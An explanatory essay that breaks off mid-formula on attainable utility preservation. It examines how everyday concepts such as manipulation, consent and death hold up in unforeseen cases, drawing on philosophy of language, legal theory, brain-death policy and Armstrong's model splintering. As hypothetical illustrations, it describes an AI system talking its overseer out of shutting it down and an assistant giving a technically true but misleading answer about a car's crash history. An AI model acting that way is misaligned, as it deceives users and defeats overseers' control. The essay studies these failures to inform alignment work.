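# Whether everyday concepts such as manipulation and consent hold in situations people have never faced

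## What does it mean for a concept to break down?

People learn words such as "manipulation", "consent" and "honesty" from familiar cases, and mostly agree on how to use them without having written down a definition. Philosophers of language and of law have long asked what happens to such words when an unforeseen case arises. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, now ask this too, because they want AI systems to follow rules containing these words in situations no person has faced.

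Suppose an AI assistant can predict a user's reply to every possible wording of a question, and its developer has told it not to manipulate anyone. A user asks for help deciding whether to move her father into a care home. She will choose the care home if the assistant begins with the risk of a fall, but will keep him where he is if it begins with his attachment to his garden. Both openings are true and relevant. A bland summary of the two considerations would also lead to a choice the assistant foresees, as would silence. It is unclear which of these would be manipulation, because people formed their idea of it by dealing with friends, salesmen and politicians who could only roughly predict the effect of their words. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives manipulation as his leading example of a concept that AI systems will have to extend to unfamiliar situations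 like this. He points out that the assistant may be unable to settle the question by asking the user, since her answer would depend on how it presented the problem.

Alignment researchers call a case out of distribution when it is unlike the cases from which a person or an AI system learned the concept. A concept can still hold in an unfamiliar case. For example, a child who has only seen cats in houses will recognise one on a ship. Problems arise when the new case lacks something that all the old cases had and that nobody had thought to mention.

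### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, named this problem "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945). He was arguing against verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. On that view, to understand "There is a cat next door" is to know which observations would establish it. Waismann replied that no list of observations could conclusively establish the statement. A person might go into the next room, see the cat, stroke it and hear it purr, but the animal could later grow to a gigantic size, or die and come back to life. We could then call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and nothing in the earlier use of "cat" favours either description.

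In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Inspecting *a* more closely will not settle the question, because the rules for using the concept don't cover the case.

Waismann argued that scientific terms can break down as "cat" does. His example was gold, which seems to have an exact test because its spectrum has characteristic lines. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but emitted a new kind of radiation. People had defined gold only well enough to distinguish it from other metals and from alloys, because that was all they needed, and had left the concept undefined in other respects. Adding a clause about radiation would close one gap but leave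 others that nobody has yet thought of. Waismann claimed this was true of most empirical concepts.

Vagueness is a different defect, the lack of a sharp boundary among familiar cases. "Heap", "pink" and "bald" are vague. Everyone has seen men with thinning hair, yet people cannot say at which hair baldness begins. A stipulated rule can fix this, at least for a given purpose. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, offer the rule that a man is tall if he measures 1.835 metres or more. Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can write a rule for a gap without knowing where it is. He did not wholly separate the two ideas, though. Thornton (2023) notes in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Waismann also described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". The paper *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for failing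 to distinguish what a word leaves undecided from what people are merely unable to find out.

The distinction limits what a careful developer can do in advance. She can sharpen a vague word, for example by telling an assistant how many reminders a day amount to pestering, but she cannot give it a rule for every situation she has failed to imagine. Once an awkward case has arrived, the concept is often easy to repair. Shapiro and Roberts list the usual methods: speakers settle the case by decision, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms. All of these require people to notice the case and have time to discuss it, which may not happen when an AI system acts quickly on its own.

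### Vehicles in the park

Courts routinely face unforeseen cases, and the best-known account of how they handle them comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate, and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases that resemble the standard ones in some respects and differ in others. Judges cannot settle these debatable cases by logic alone. They have to decide whether the word covers roller skates, for example, and take responsibility for the consequences.

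Hart also described how a judge can avoid the decision. The judge takes some features of an ordinary car (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treats them as the meaning of "vehicle" in every context. Under this definition, the rule bans a child's electric toy car and allows bicycles, regardless of what anyone wanted the rule to do. An explicit, precise definition drawn from typical cases can therefore still classify new cases badly.

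According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart's main target was the legal realists, American theorists who stressed that legal rules settle little. Hart thought they had focused too much on difficult appeals and forgotten the many cases that never reach court. His point also applies to "manipulation", since most everyday uses of the word are easy. It is less reassuring about AI systems, though. People rarely face hard cases because they keep meeting the same sorts of situation, but Carlsmith expects highly capable systems to face unfamiliar dilemmas about manipulation constantly.

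Hart took up Waismann's phrase in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he argued that, quite apart from the limits of language, people cannot settle every case in advance because they have two connected handicaps. They do not know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring, and so they have not decided what they want in those circumstances. The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars. They never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so they have no aim on that point for a judge to discover. When the toy car arrives, someone weighs the two and makes the aim more definite. An AI system with better foresight than any legislature would suffer less from ignorance of fact, but it still could not foresee its way to a decision that the people whose aim it is have not yet made.

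Some concepts need fewer such decisions than others. Hart observed that legislators can forbid killing outright, instead of setting a standard such as "due respect for human life", because few circumstances change how people regard a killing. Exceptions such as self-defence are few and easy to describe. What "reasonable care" requires, however, depends on which interests are at stake, so people have to weigh those interests in each new case. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction among the things an AI system might do. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that a system should not kill everyone or copy itself out of its developer's control. Manipulation is more like reasonable care. Brainwashing is an obvious example, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric because so much depends on the circumstances.

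Scholars dispute how much Hart's idea has in common with Waismann's. Hart credited Waismann in a note, but Thornton argues that they described different phenomena and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness. The examples partly support him, since roller skates were familiar in 1958 but no one has met a cat that comes back from the dead. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) rejects the further claim that law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. Hart's account is still useful here because it adds to Waismann's the point that extending a word to a new case involves choosing between interests.

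In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) attacked the theory's treatment of clear cases, which had looked like its safest part. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would forbid local patriots from mounting a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, so the doubt cannot arise because it is unclear whether the word applies. Fuller argued that people only seem to apply the rule by its wording. A noisy car must stay out whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or to protect pedestrians, so nobody has to ask which purpose it serves. To decide whether the truck is allowed, people do have to ask.

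Fuller's other example is a law that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train dozes off, sitting upright and snoring gently. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Although only the passenger slept, Fuller invites the reader to agree that a judge could fine the man with the blanket, release the passenger and remain faithful to the law.

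These examples show that purpose can matter in the core, but wording may still settle some cases. One may reply that the truck is a vehicle and the rule excludes it, even though the result is silly. Schauer sees the deeper disagreement as one about how formal law should be, and legal systems can differ on this. Developers of AI systems have to make a comparable choice. An assistant that keeps to the wording of its instructions is easier to predict, but it will sometimes produce silly results like excluding the memorial truck. An assistant that reasons from the purpose of its instructions has to know what that purpose is. In the care-home case, it is unclear whether the ban on manipulation exists to protect the user's control over her choice or the quality of that choice. Lying to her would usually harm both, but a true opening sentence with a foreseen effect might serve one and harm the other.

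### Definitions built from everyday words

Two properties that alignment researchers hope to give AI systems depend on words of this kind. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct, redirect or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Intent alignment means that the system tries to do what its user or overseer wants. These properties are attractive partly because neither requires anyone to write out human values in full, since the system defers to people or serves them.

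The definitions need rough words such as "manipulating". Imagine a system that never tampers with its off-switch and would stop at once if an overseer pressed it, but that spends an hour talking her out of pressing it. The system responds correctly to the switch, yet she has no real control. The definition of corrigibility includes the word "manipulating" to exclude such conduct. Applying it requires distinguishing between manipulating an overseer and informing her, because a system that withheld relevant facts would also take the decision away from her.

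Intent alignment relies on the word "want" in the same way. The woman in the care-home case does not yet want either outcome, and the assistant's first sentence will determine which one she comes to want. The assistant meets the definition if it then carries out her wishes, whichever sentence it opened with. The verb "correct" has a similar weakness. An overseer who changes a system's goals is correcting it if the change reflects her own judgement, but it is much less clear that she has corrected anything if the system led her to that judgement.

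### Indeterminacy, divergence and false presupposition

"Breaking down" covers at least three different failures, and they need different remedies.

A concept is indeterminate in a given case when neither the facts nor the established use of the word determine whether it applies. Carlsmith gives the example of a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a grid of cells that copies itself by following simple rules. Whether the pattern is alive may be indeterminate. If so, further study of it would not help, and people could only decide whether to call it alive or leave the question open. They can often safely leave it open because, as Carlsmith notes, the features that make something a doubtful example of life may also deprive it of what people value in living things.

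Divergence occurs when an AI system and its users extend a concept in different ways. Carlsmith calls an AI system's slightly inhuman version of honesty "schmonesty". Suppose an assistant has learned that honesty means never stating a falsehood. A buyer asks whether a used car has ever crashed, and the assistant replies that the present owner has never crashed it, although the assistant has records showing that the previous owner did. Users would call the reply dishonest, but it is honest by the assistant's standard. Users do have an answer in this case, and the assistant has missed it. The two concepts may agree on every training example, so good behaviour on those examples gives little assurance about other cases. Carlsmith does not think every such difference is dangerous. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest where it matters, and he thinks the same may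 be true of an AI system.

A false presupposition is something untrue that the concept takes for granted. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother", an example they take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Adoption and step-parents aside, speakers could once assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and reared it. Medical technology has made that assumption false in some families. Asking which woman is the real mother assumes a single answer when there are now several roles, and choosing one woman would hide the difference that matters. It is better to ask instead which role should count for a given purpose, such as custody or a medical history. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers cases in which a change in the picture of the world separates features that used to go together. Shapiro and Roberts treat failed presuppositions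 as one way in which open texture comes to light, so this failure often brings indeterminacy with it. But the repair is different, because people have to replace the concept and cannot simply rule on the case.

In the care-home case, it is hard to tell which failure has occurred. Perhaps the concept is indeterminate, because existing practice leaves it undecided whether a speaker manipulates someone by choosing a true and relevant opening whose effect he foresees. Perhaps the assistant's concept diverges from its users', who would condemn the choice on reflection, while the assistant would allow it because it learned "manipulation" from examples of lying and bullying. Or the word may carry a false presupposition, that a speaker can always find some wording whose effect he does not control, which is untrue of this assistant. The case is strange, but that does not make it trivial, as it may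 for the automaton. Carlsmith holds that the systematic manipulation of people by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. A developer who mistook divergence for indeterminacy would treat the assistant's mistake as an open question. If she mistook a false presupposition for divergence, she would keep collecting examples to teach the assistant a distinction that no longer exists in its situation.

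## Does an unforeseen case already have a right answer?

An AI assistant can be mistaken about whether it is manipulating someone only if the word "manipulating" already either applies or doesn't apply to what it is doing. If there is already an answer, a developer can look for it and teach it to the system; otherwise, she has to ask who should decide, and how. Philosophers have looked for the answer in the nature of the things people talk about, in how the word has been used, and in what people would conclude if they thought the matter through.

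### Water, gold and consent

Waismann thought existing use left it undecided whether his metal with the strange radiation was gold. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory on which many such cases do have an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. In 1750 no chemist on either planet knew what the local liquid was made of, so a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam held that the man's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. A traveller from Earth who called the liquid on Twin Earth "water"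 would have been wrong, though scientists would have needed about fifty years to find out.

On this account people fix the meaning of "water" with samples. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that other things count as water if they are the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Putnam stated the condition for every possible world W:

*x* is water in W if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" in the actual world.

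Because the sample always comes from the actual world, the word "water" picks out the same substance in every imaginable situation. Kripke called such terms rigid. The everyday tests for water only help people find samples, and they can pick the wrong one, such as a glass of gin. Most speakers don't need to know what the samples have in common, because they can rely on other people in their society to identify the substance. A man who buys a gold ring, for example, relies on someone else to tell gold from brass.

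The theory settles whether Waismann's metal is gold. Gold is whatever shares the samples' underlying structure, which chemists now take to be atoms with 79 protons. If the new metal has that structure, it is gold with an unexpected property, and otherwise it is something else. David Lewis, another American philosopher, generalised the idea in 1983. Past use of a word fits endlessly many possible meanings, including silly ones such as "gold if found before 2030, otherwise silver". Lewis proposed that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its past use, meaning the one whose instances really resemble each other most.

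Even with water, people have to decide part of the answer. Putnam explained "same liquid" as having the same important physical properties, and someone has to judge which properties are important. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, freezes at nearly 4 °C. A chemist may call it water, but someone filling an aquarium should not treat it as water.

"Consent" leaves far more to judgement. The samples include a patient's signature before an operation, a homeowner's invitation to a guest and a yes to a sexual partner. No future science will find a shared inner structure in them. They belong together because people let each one make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A new kind of yes raises the question of whether people should let it do the same. Most speakers cannot leave that question to experts, as the ring buyer does with gold. Putnam noted that some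 words, such as "chair", involve no division of labour. Judges and ethics committees do rule on consent, but a patient who disagrees with them has not made the same sort of error as someone who mistakes brass for gold.

A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, could reply that consent has a nature of its own which people may get wrong. But chemists could test their guesses about water against actual water, and Carlsmith points out that ethics offers no such feedback. Opinions may change and even converge, but that does not show whether the consensus is right. Even if a right answer exists, it is of little use to a developer if nobody can check it.

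### The islanders and the aeroplane

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described a case where past use supports two answers equally well. Jackman (1999) adapts it in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. In Jackman's version, birds are the only things that fly on an isolated island. The islanders call them "aves", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. One day an islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave. When it lands and he discovers that it is a machine, he concludes that some aves are not alive.

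If Edwin had first come across the aeroplane on the ground, he would have said that it was not an ave. When he then saw it take off, he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. In both stories he believes that he is using the word as he always has, and his neighbours agree. The order of events determined whether he called the aeroplane an ave, and nobody noticed that there was a choice to make.

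Past use still rules out many meanings. Jackman calls a consistent way of using a word an equilibrium. An equilibrium is accessible to speakers if it preserves enough of their firmly held beliefs and habits of applying the word, and no other equilibrium preserves significantly more. "Ave" could have come to mean "bird" or "flying thing", but not "fish".

Jackman also takes a real case from Wilson. Around 1820, naturalists named a zebra native to Kenya "Grant's zebra". A few years later they named a different-looking animal from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one type gradually shades into the other, and that both are races of a single species. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. This is awkward for Lewis's proposal, because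 the race and the species are both respectable biological groupings, so the animals themselves did not determine which one the name stood for.

What did "ave" mean before the aeroplane came? Hartry Field had offered an answer to this kind of question in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), using an example from physics. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued that "mass", as Newtonians used the word, partially referred to each of two quantities that relativity distinguishes, without referring determinately to either. Proper mass is a body's mass at rest and is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass is proper mass multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. The multiplier is 1.25 at 60 per cent of the speed of light, but for an airliner it differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion,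 so Newton's followers never needed to tell the two quantities apart. Some of their statements fit only proper mass, such as the claim that a body's mass does not change with its speed, and others fit only relativistic mass, such as the claim that momentum is exactly mass times velocity.

Field gave rules for evaluating the old statements rather than dismissing them as meaningless. A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate meaning, false if it is false on every candidate, and neither if the candidates disagree. Jackman applies these rules to the island, where "Some aves are tasty" was true, "Aves are found only on this island" was false, and "All aves lay eggs" was neither. A developer can use the same check. If an assistant lies to a user to get her savings, it manipulates her on any reasonable candidate meaning of "manipulate", so the developer need not choose between them. The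 case of the care-home assistant, which picks a true opening and foresees its effect, is more like the egg sentence, because the candidate meanings seem to disagree about it.

Jackman favors the view that later use helps fix what a word meant earlier. On this view, once the islanders have settled on using "ave" for flying things, the word always meant "flying thing", much as an election can make an earlier prediction true. He limits this to equilibria, or settled patterns of use, that were accessible at the time. English speakers once called boys "girls" too, for example, and today's narrower use does not show that they were mistaken. Critics find the view hard to believe. The manuscript *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* raises the objection that Edwin could have understood the word in one way throughout only if he already had a belief that left room for events he could not foresee,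 and that nobody has explained how he could have such a belief. Wilson thought evidence for what a word covers should come from what one can reasonably extrapolate from practice at the time.

Whoever is right about the past, an islander cannot use Jackman's view to decide how to classify the aeroplane today, because either answer the islanders could reach would become correct once they adopted it. Their answer would become correct even if somebody who wanted it had arranged for Edwin to see the aeroplane in the air first.

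### Reflective equilibrium

Edwin might have done better to imagine both encounters before saying anything, and then to ask what the islanders use the word for. They have reason to leave aeroplanes out if they use "ave" mainly to tell hunters what is worth catching, and reason to include them if they use it mainly to warn people about things that may drop on them from above.

This sort of thinking aims at what John Rawls, the American political philosopher, called reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Carlsmith illustrates the procedure with the concept of knowledge. Someone proposes that knowledge is justified true belief. A critic then describes a woman who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people hesitate to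 say that she knows the time. The proposer can revise the definition to fit this hesitation, or keep the definition and dismiss the hesitation if the definition is simple and attractive enough.

One objection to the method is that it cannot correct bad starting judgements. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, argued in 1979 that people who make their moral judgements cohere may only be rearranging their prejudices. A slave-owner could have made his principles agree closely with his judgements about cases and still approved of slavery.

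A further objection, which matters more for new cases, is that people may reach different conclusions because they start with different judgements or because they revise the same judgements differently. One person gives up an intuition to save a simple principle where another would complicate the principle, and the method contains no rule for deciding between them. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to medical experiments on pigs. He says that different value systems can give different verdicts, and that even within one value system people could refine the concepts in more than one way. Nobody has reflected for long enough to test whether everyone would eventually agree, as a defender of reflection may claim, and a developer could not wait for the result.

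Reflection still removes some accidental influences on judgment. Once an islander has considered both encounters, his answer no longer depends on which came first, and he can give his neighbours a reason that they can dispute. However, islanders with other purposes might not reach the same answer.

### Caring about an answer that does not exist

Carlsmith, writing in January 2026, accepts that there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, but he does not conclude that any extension will do. People may still care which extension is chosen, even if they do not understand well what they want, and what they want may be complicated and depend on accidents of human psychology. They may be attached to one way of extending their concepts because it is theirs. Similarly, no fact determines the missing bars of an unfinished requiem, but listeners care very much whether a completion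 sounds like the composer.

He suspects that this holds outside ethics too. When a new scientific picture replaces an old one, he thinks that whether an old concept still applies or gets dropped may depend partly on people's dispositions. He doesn't assume that everyone has the same dispositions. He sees "whose version of philosophy?" as the same kind of question as whom an AI system should be aligned to.

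If Carlsmith is right, an AI system that extends "consent" to a new case cannot be wrong in the way a chemist can be wrong about water. It can still extend the concept in a way that the people concerned would reject, and they would have grounds to complain even though the system had overlooked no fact. Developers therefore have less reason to be reassured by the lack of a predetermined right answer.

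Doubtful cases of manipulation need not matter less than clear ones. Carlsmith suggested that the self-replicating pattern matters less as well as being doubtful, but the care-home case is different. It is doubtful because no speaker has ever predicted a listener so well, and if anything that increases what the woman stands to lose. Doubt also matters when an all-or-nothing decision depends on whether a word applies. A surgeon must either take out a patient's heart or leave it in, even if the patient is not clearly alive or dead.

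### Death after the ventilator

For most of history, doctors did not need to say which bodily failure constitutes death, because when breathing stopped, the heart and brain failed within minutes, and when the brain failed, breathing stopped. The mechanical ventilator, which came into wide use in hospitals in the 1950s, separated these events. A patient whose brain no longer functioned could still have warm skin and a beating heart.

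In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors declare such patients dead. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, listed the signs: no response to any stimulus, no movement or unaided breathing, and no reflexes, with a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity as confirmation. Doctors had to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests after 24 hours. The committee gave two practical reasons for the change, not discoveries about death. These patients were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplantation. A surgeon had performed the first human heart transplant only the previous December.

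The committee could have kept the existing meaning of "death" and proposed that doctors be allowed to switch off the ventilator. By extending the meaning instead, it also extended everything that already depended on the word, including burial, inheritance and the law of homicide.

A biological theory came to support the new criterion. According to the Hastings Center's *The Enigma of Brain Death*, the brain keeps the body working as an integrated whole, so the body soon dies without it. The Uniform Determination of Death Act was drafted in 1980 as a model law for US states, according to Bernat's *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023). Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain". On this theory death, like gold, had one underlying nature, the collapse of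 the organism, and doctors could detect it in either of these two ways.

The theory was wrong. The same Hastings Center commentary explains that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research company, notes that brain-dead patients have gone through puberty and carried pregnancies. If the word had referred to the collapse of the organism, doctors should have announced that these patients were alive. Some critics of brain death did conclude this, but hospitals went on declaring brain death and surgeons went on removing organs. They kept applying the word to the same patients without the theory that had justified doing so.

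Medical practice does not match the wording of the Act either. According to an earlier commentary from the Hastings Center, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead keep some function in the hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, as shown by how their kidneys concentrate urine. To satisfy the Act literally, doctors would have to test for the loss of the hormones that this region controls, but no country requires them to, according to Scientific American.

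In 2021, some forty years after the Act, the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to revise it and invited more than a hundred experts to help. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists some of the committee's questions, including whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible" and what to do about the hypothalamus. One option in the 2023 draft would have brought the law into line with the tests by defining brain death as permanent coma, with no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that this replaced the death of the whole brain with the death of part of it.

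The commission suspended the work indefinitely in the autumn of 2023. Scientific American attributes the pause to concern that people's views about death were too diverse for the states to adopt a new text widely. In an email quoted by the advocacy outlet Heartland Daily News, the committee's leaders told participants that they would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent". The committee had been looking for something like a reflective equilibrium that people with different views of death could share, but did not reach one despite two years of work, expert advice and a common body of medical evidence. Ariane Lewis, who surveyed the organisations involved, told Medical Xpress (2023) that it remains unclear which tests the law requires, and that doctors have no legal guidance when a family rejects the diagnosis.

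The repair still worked well enough to use. A model statute followed the Harvard report twelve years later, and doctors have since relied on brain death to decide when to stop treatment and when to take organs. The practical needs that prompted the change in 1968 kept the practice going after its biological rationale failed, but they did not settle the question about the hypothalamus.

### Restarting the circulation

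A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, has made the other half of the Act difficult to apply. Many organ donors are not brain dead but have catastrophic brain injuries, and their families agree to withdraw life support. The heart then stops, and doctors normally wait five minutes before declaring the patient dead, as Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* describes. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may remove the organs only after that declaration. Because the delay starves the organs of oxygen, surgeons using the newer technique clamp the blood vessels to the brain and restart blood flow through the rest of the body with a pump. The heart may begin to beat again.

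In a 2021 statement quoted in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), the American College of Physicians objected that if circulation can return, the doctors' finding that it had stopped irreversibly was apparently inaccurate. The patient then counts as dead only because the brain has failed, and it has failed because the surgeons cut off its blood. The Act's drafters set out two criteria for death and assumed that nobody would reverse one in a patient and then cause the other.

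The proposed change from "irreversible" to "permanent" would not have solved the problem. Doctors could sometimes restart a heart after five minutes, but they do not try, because the family has agreed to stop treatment. So "permanent", meaning that circulation will not return, describes ordinary donation after the heart stops better than "irreversible" does. But with the pump, circulation does return. Defenders of the technique could say that only circulation to the brain counts, but that would revise the concept again and make the state of the brain decisive in every case.

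The disagreement has high stakes on both sides. Stein's NPR report, *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), says that more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant and that about 12 die each day because there are too few organs. It also quotes the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, who says of the technique, "It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead." Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, told Stein that she and her colleagues had seen signs of life when blood got back to the brain.

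On 6 November 2026 the board of the US organ transplant network approved the first national policy on the technique, effective 6 December. Surgeons are to clamp the vessels to the brain and also cut openings in them, so that any blood that passes a faulty clamp drains away. The policy also recommends against drugs that would paralyse donors and hide their movements. Morgan and other critics replied that most surgeons already clamp and cut. These precautions make it less likely that a donor could feel anything, whether or not "dead" is the right word for him. They do not address Ross's objection, which is to restarting the circulation at all.

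## What is model splintering, and how is concept extrapolation meant to repair it?

"Death" became hard to apply once the ventilator separated features that had always gone together. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has built a theory of such cases for AI systems. He calls this separation model splintering and its repair concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from the cases where people or machines learned it to new ones in a way its users would accept. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 18 of the podcast AXRP, he placed these cases on a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change in someone's picture of what exists.

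### Features, environments and predictions

Armstrong wanted a description that would fit models in physics, in statistics and in everyday thought. What they have in common is that anyone who knows some facts can use the model to work out others. He writes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}.

F is the set of features, the properties and quantities that the model describes. E is the set of environments, the situations in which the model holds. Q is a probability distribution that gives the model's predictions. Q(A | B) is the probability that the environment belongs to the set A, given that it belongs to the set B. In the ideal gas model, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The environments are those with ordinary pressures and temperatures, and Q links the four features so that any three determine the fourth.

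Real gases depart slightly from the ideal law, each in its own way. The van der Waals equation allows for this by adding a feature, the volume that a given quantity of the molecules takes up. The old model had a single environment for a litre of gas at a standard temperature and pressure. The new one has several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. A map, q, turns each detailed description back into the rough one by dropping the extra feature. The new model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, is a refinement of M if q reaches every environment in E and if the new predictions, put back into the old terms, are at least as good as the old ones. The translated prediction is

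Q₀′(A | B) = Q′(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)),

where q⁻¹(A) is the set of all detailed environments that the old model would have put in A. "At least as good" means some mixture of accuracy and simplicity, which Armstrong leaves open. E′ may also contain environments with no counterpart in E, and these are where the trouble starts.

Suppose an AI system's goal is a reward function R, a rule that assigns a score to each environment. When the system moves to the new model M′, it needs a rule R′ in the new terms. Armstrong calls R′ a refactoring of R if the two agree wherever the old model applied, so that R′(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that q can translate into the old terms. Many rules pass this test, because the test doesn't restrict the scores of environments that the old model left out. A refactoring is natural if it is also simple to state in the new features. The reward function carries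 over if it has one natural refactoring, and splinters if it has none or has several that disagree. The same definitions apply to a concept if it is treated as a rule that scores 1 where the concept applies and 0 elsewhere. For example, the Newtonian concept of mass splinters under special relativity, because the two quantities that Field distinguished are both natural successors to it.

Without the restriction to natural rules, every concept would splinter constantly. "Count the red objects" and "count the red objects except the one that arrives next Tuesday" agree on all past cases. Lewis's silly meaning for "gold", which changes in 2030, has the same form. Armstrong excludes such rules by preferring simple ones, much as Lewis preferred natural properties. But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. A rule that is short when stated in terms of temperature may be long when stated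 in terms of departure from normal temperature. A designer who uses the formalism can see exactly where a judgement is needed, but still has to make it herself.

### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong takes his main example from the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bleggs are blue, furry eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that do not glow and contain palladium. A supervisor trains an AI system on perfect specimens only, to pick out the rubes. She tells them apart by colour alone, but the system detects colour, shape, surface and glow, and nothing in the training favours one of these features over the others.

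Let *red*, *smooth*, *cube* and *dark* each equal 1 if the description fits an object and 0 if it does not. Then any score of the form

α·*red* + β·*smooth* + γ·*cube* + δ·*dark*, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

gives 1 to every rube in training and 0 to every blegg. Some of the weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's examples is *cube* + ½·*smooth* + ½·*dark* − *red*, which counts redness against an object but still gives every training rube a score of 1. This does no harm while the features stay together. If the system can make out only that an object is red, it can infer from Q that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and sort it correctly. But suppose a smooth, dark, blue cube arrives. The supervisor would score it 0, while the system would score it 2, as if it were two rubes.

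Neither the supervisor nor the system looked inside the objects during training. If the system later learns to detect metals and finds that many red cubes contain vanadium, the two words could also be defined by the metal an object contains.

| Object | By colour | By shape | By surface | By metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth cube with palladium (in training) | rube | rube | rube | rube |
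| Blue, furry egg with vanadium (in training) | blegg | blegg | blegg | blegg |
| Red, furry cube with palladium | rube | rube | blegg | rube |
| Red, smooth cube with vanadium | rube | rube | rube | blegg |
| Blue, furry cube with palladium | blegg | rube | blegg | rube |

The training labels cannot settle the last three rows, but knowing the purpose of the sorting might. A factory that melts the objects down should sort them by metal, whereas a toyshop would care more about colour and shape. The definition also doesn't need to cover every possible object. Armstrong points out that a crude rule is enough if workers remove the odd specimens before they reach a sorting robot. If the workers miss a few, the robot needs a way to handle them.

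The order of discovery matters here, as it did for Edwin and the aeroplane. Suppose the system at first models only colour, and learns to detect shape only after moving into the wider world. At each step it has one natural way to extend the concept, so it keeps applying it to red things and never detects the alternative. If it compares its latest model with the training data, however, it will find that "red" and "cube" fitted equally well. Armstrong therefore wants systems to check for splintering against the original training cases rather than against their previous model.

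One commenter objected that Armstrong was treating two different problems as one. A classifier that has learned from black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat, even though its model hasn't changed. The commenter would reserve "splintering" for what happens when a system revises its own features. The distinction matters because a developer can prevent the first problem by controlling which cases the system meets, and the second by limiting how it revises its model. Armstrong replied that the same remedies may work for both, and that he was most interested in what the system itself could do when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

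### Side effects, power and reward signals

Many safety proposals replace an everyday concept with a formula that matches it in ordinary cases. Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alex Turner and colleagues, is supposed to stop an AI system from gaining too much power or causing large side effects. It charges the system a penalty of

Σ |Aᵢ(action) − Aᵢ(nothing)|,

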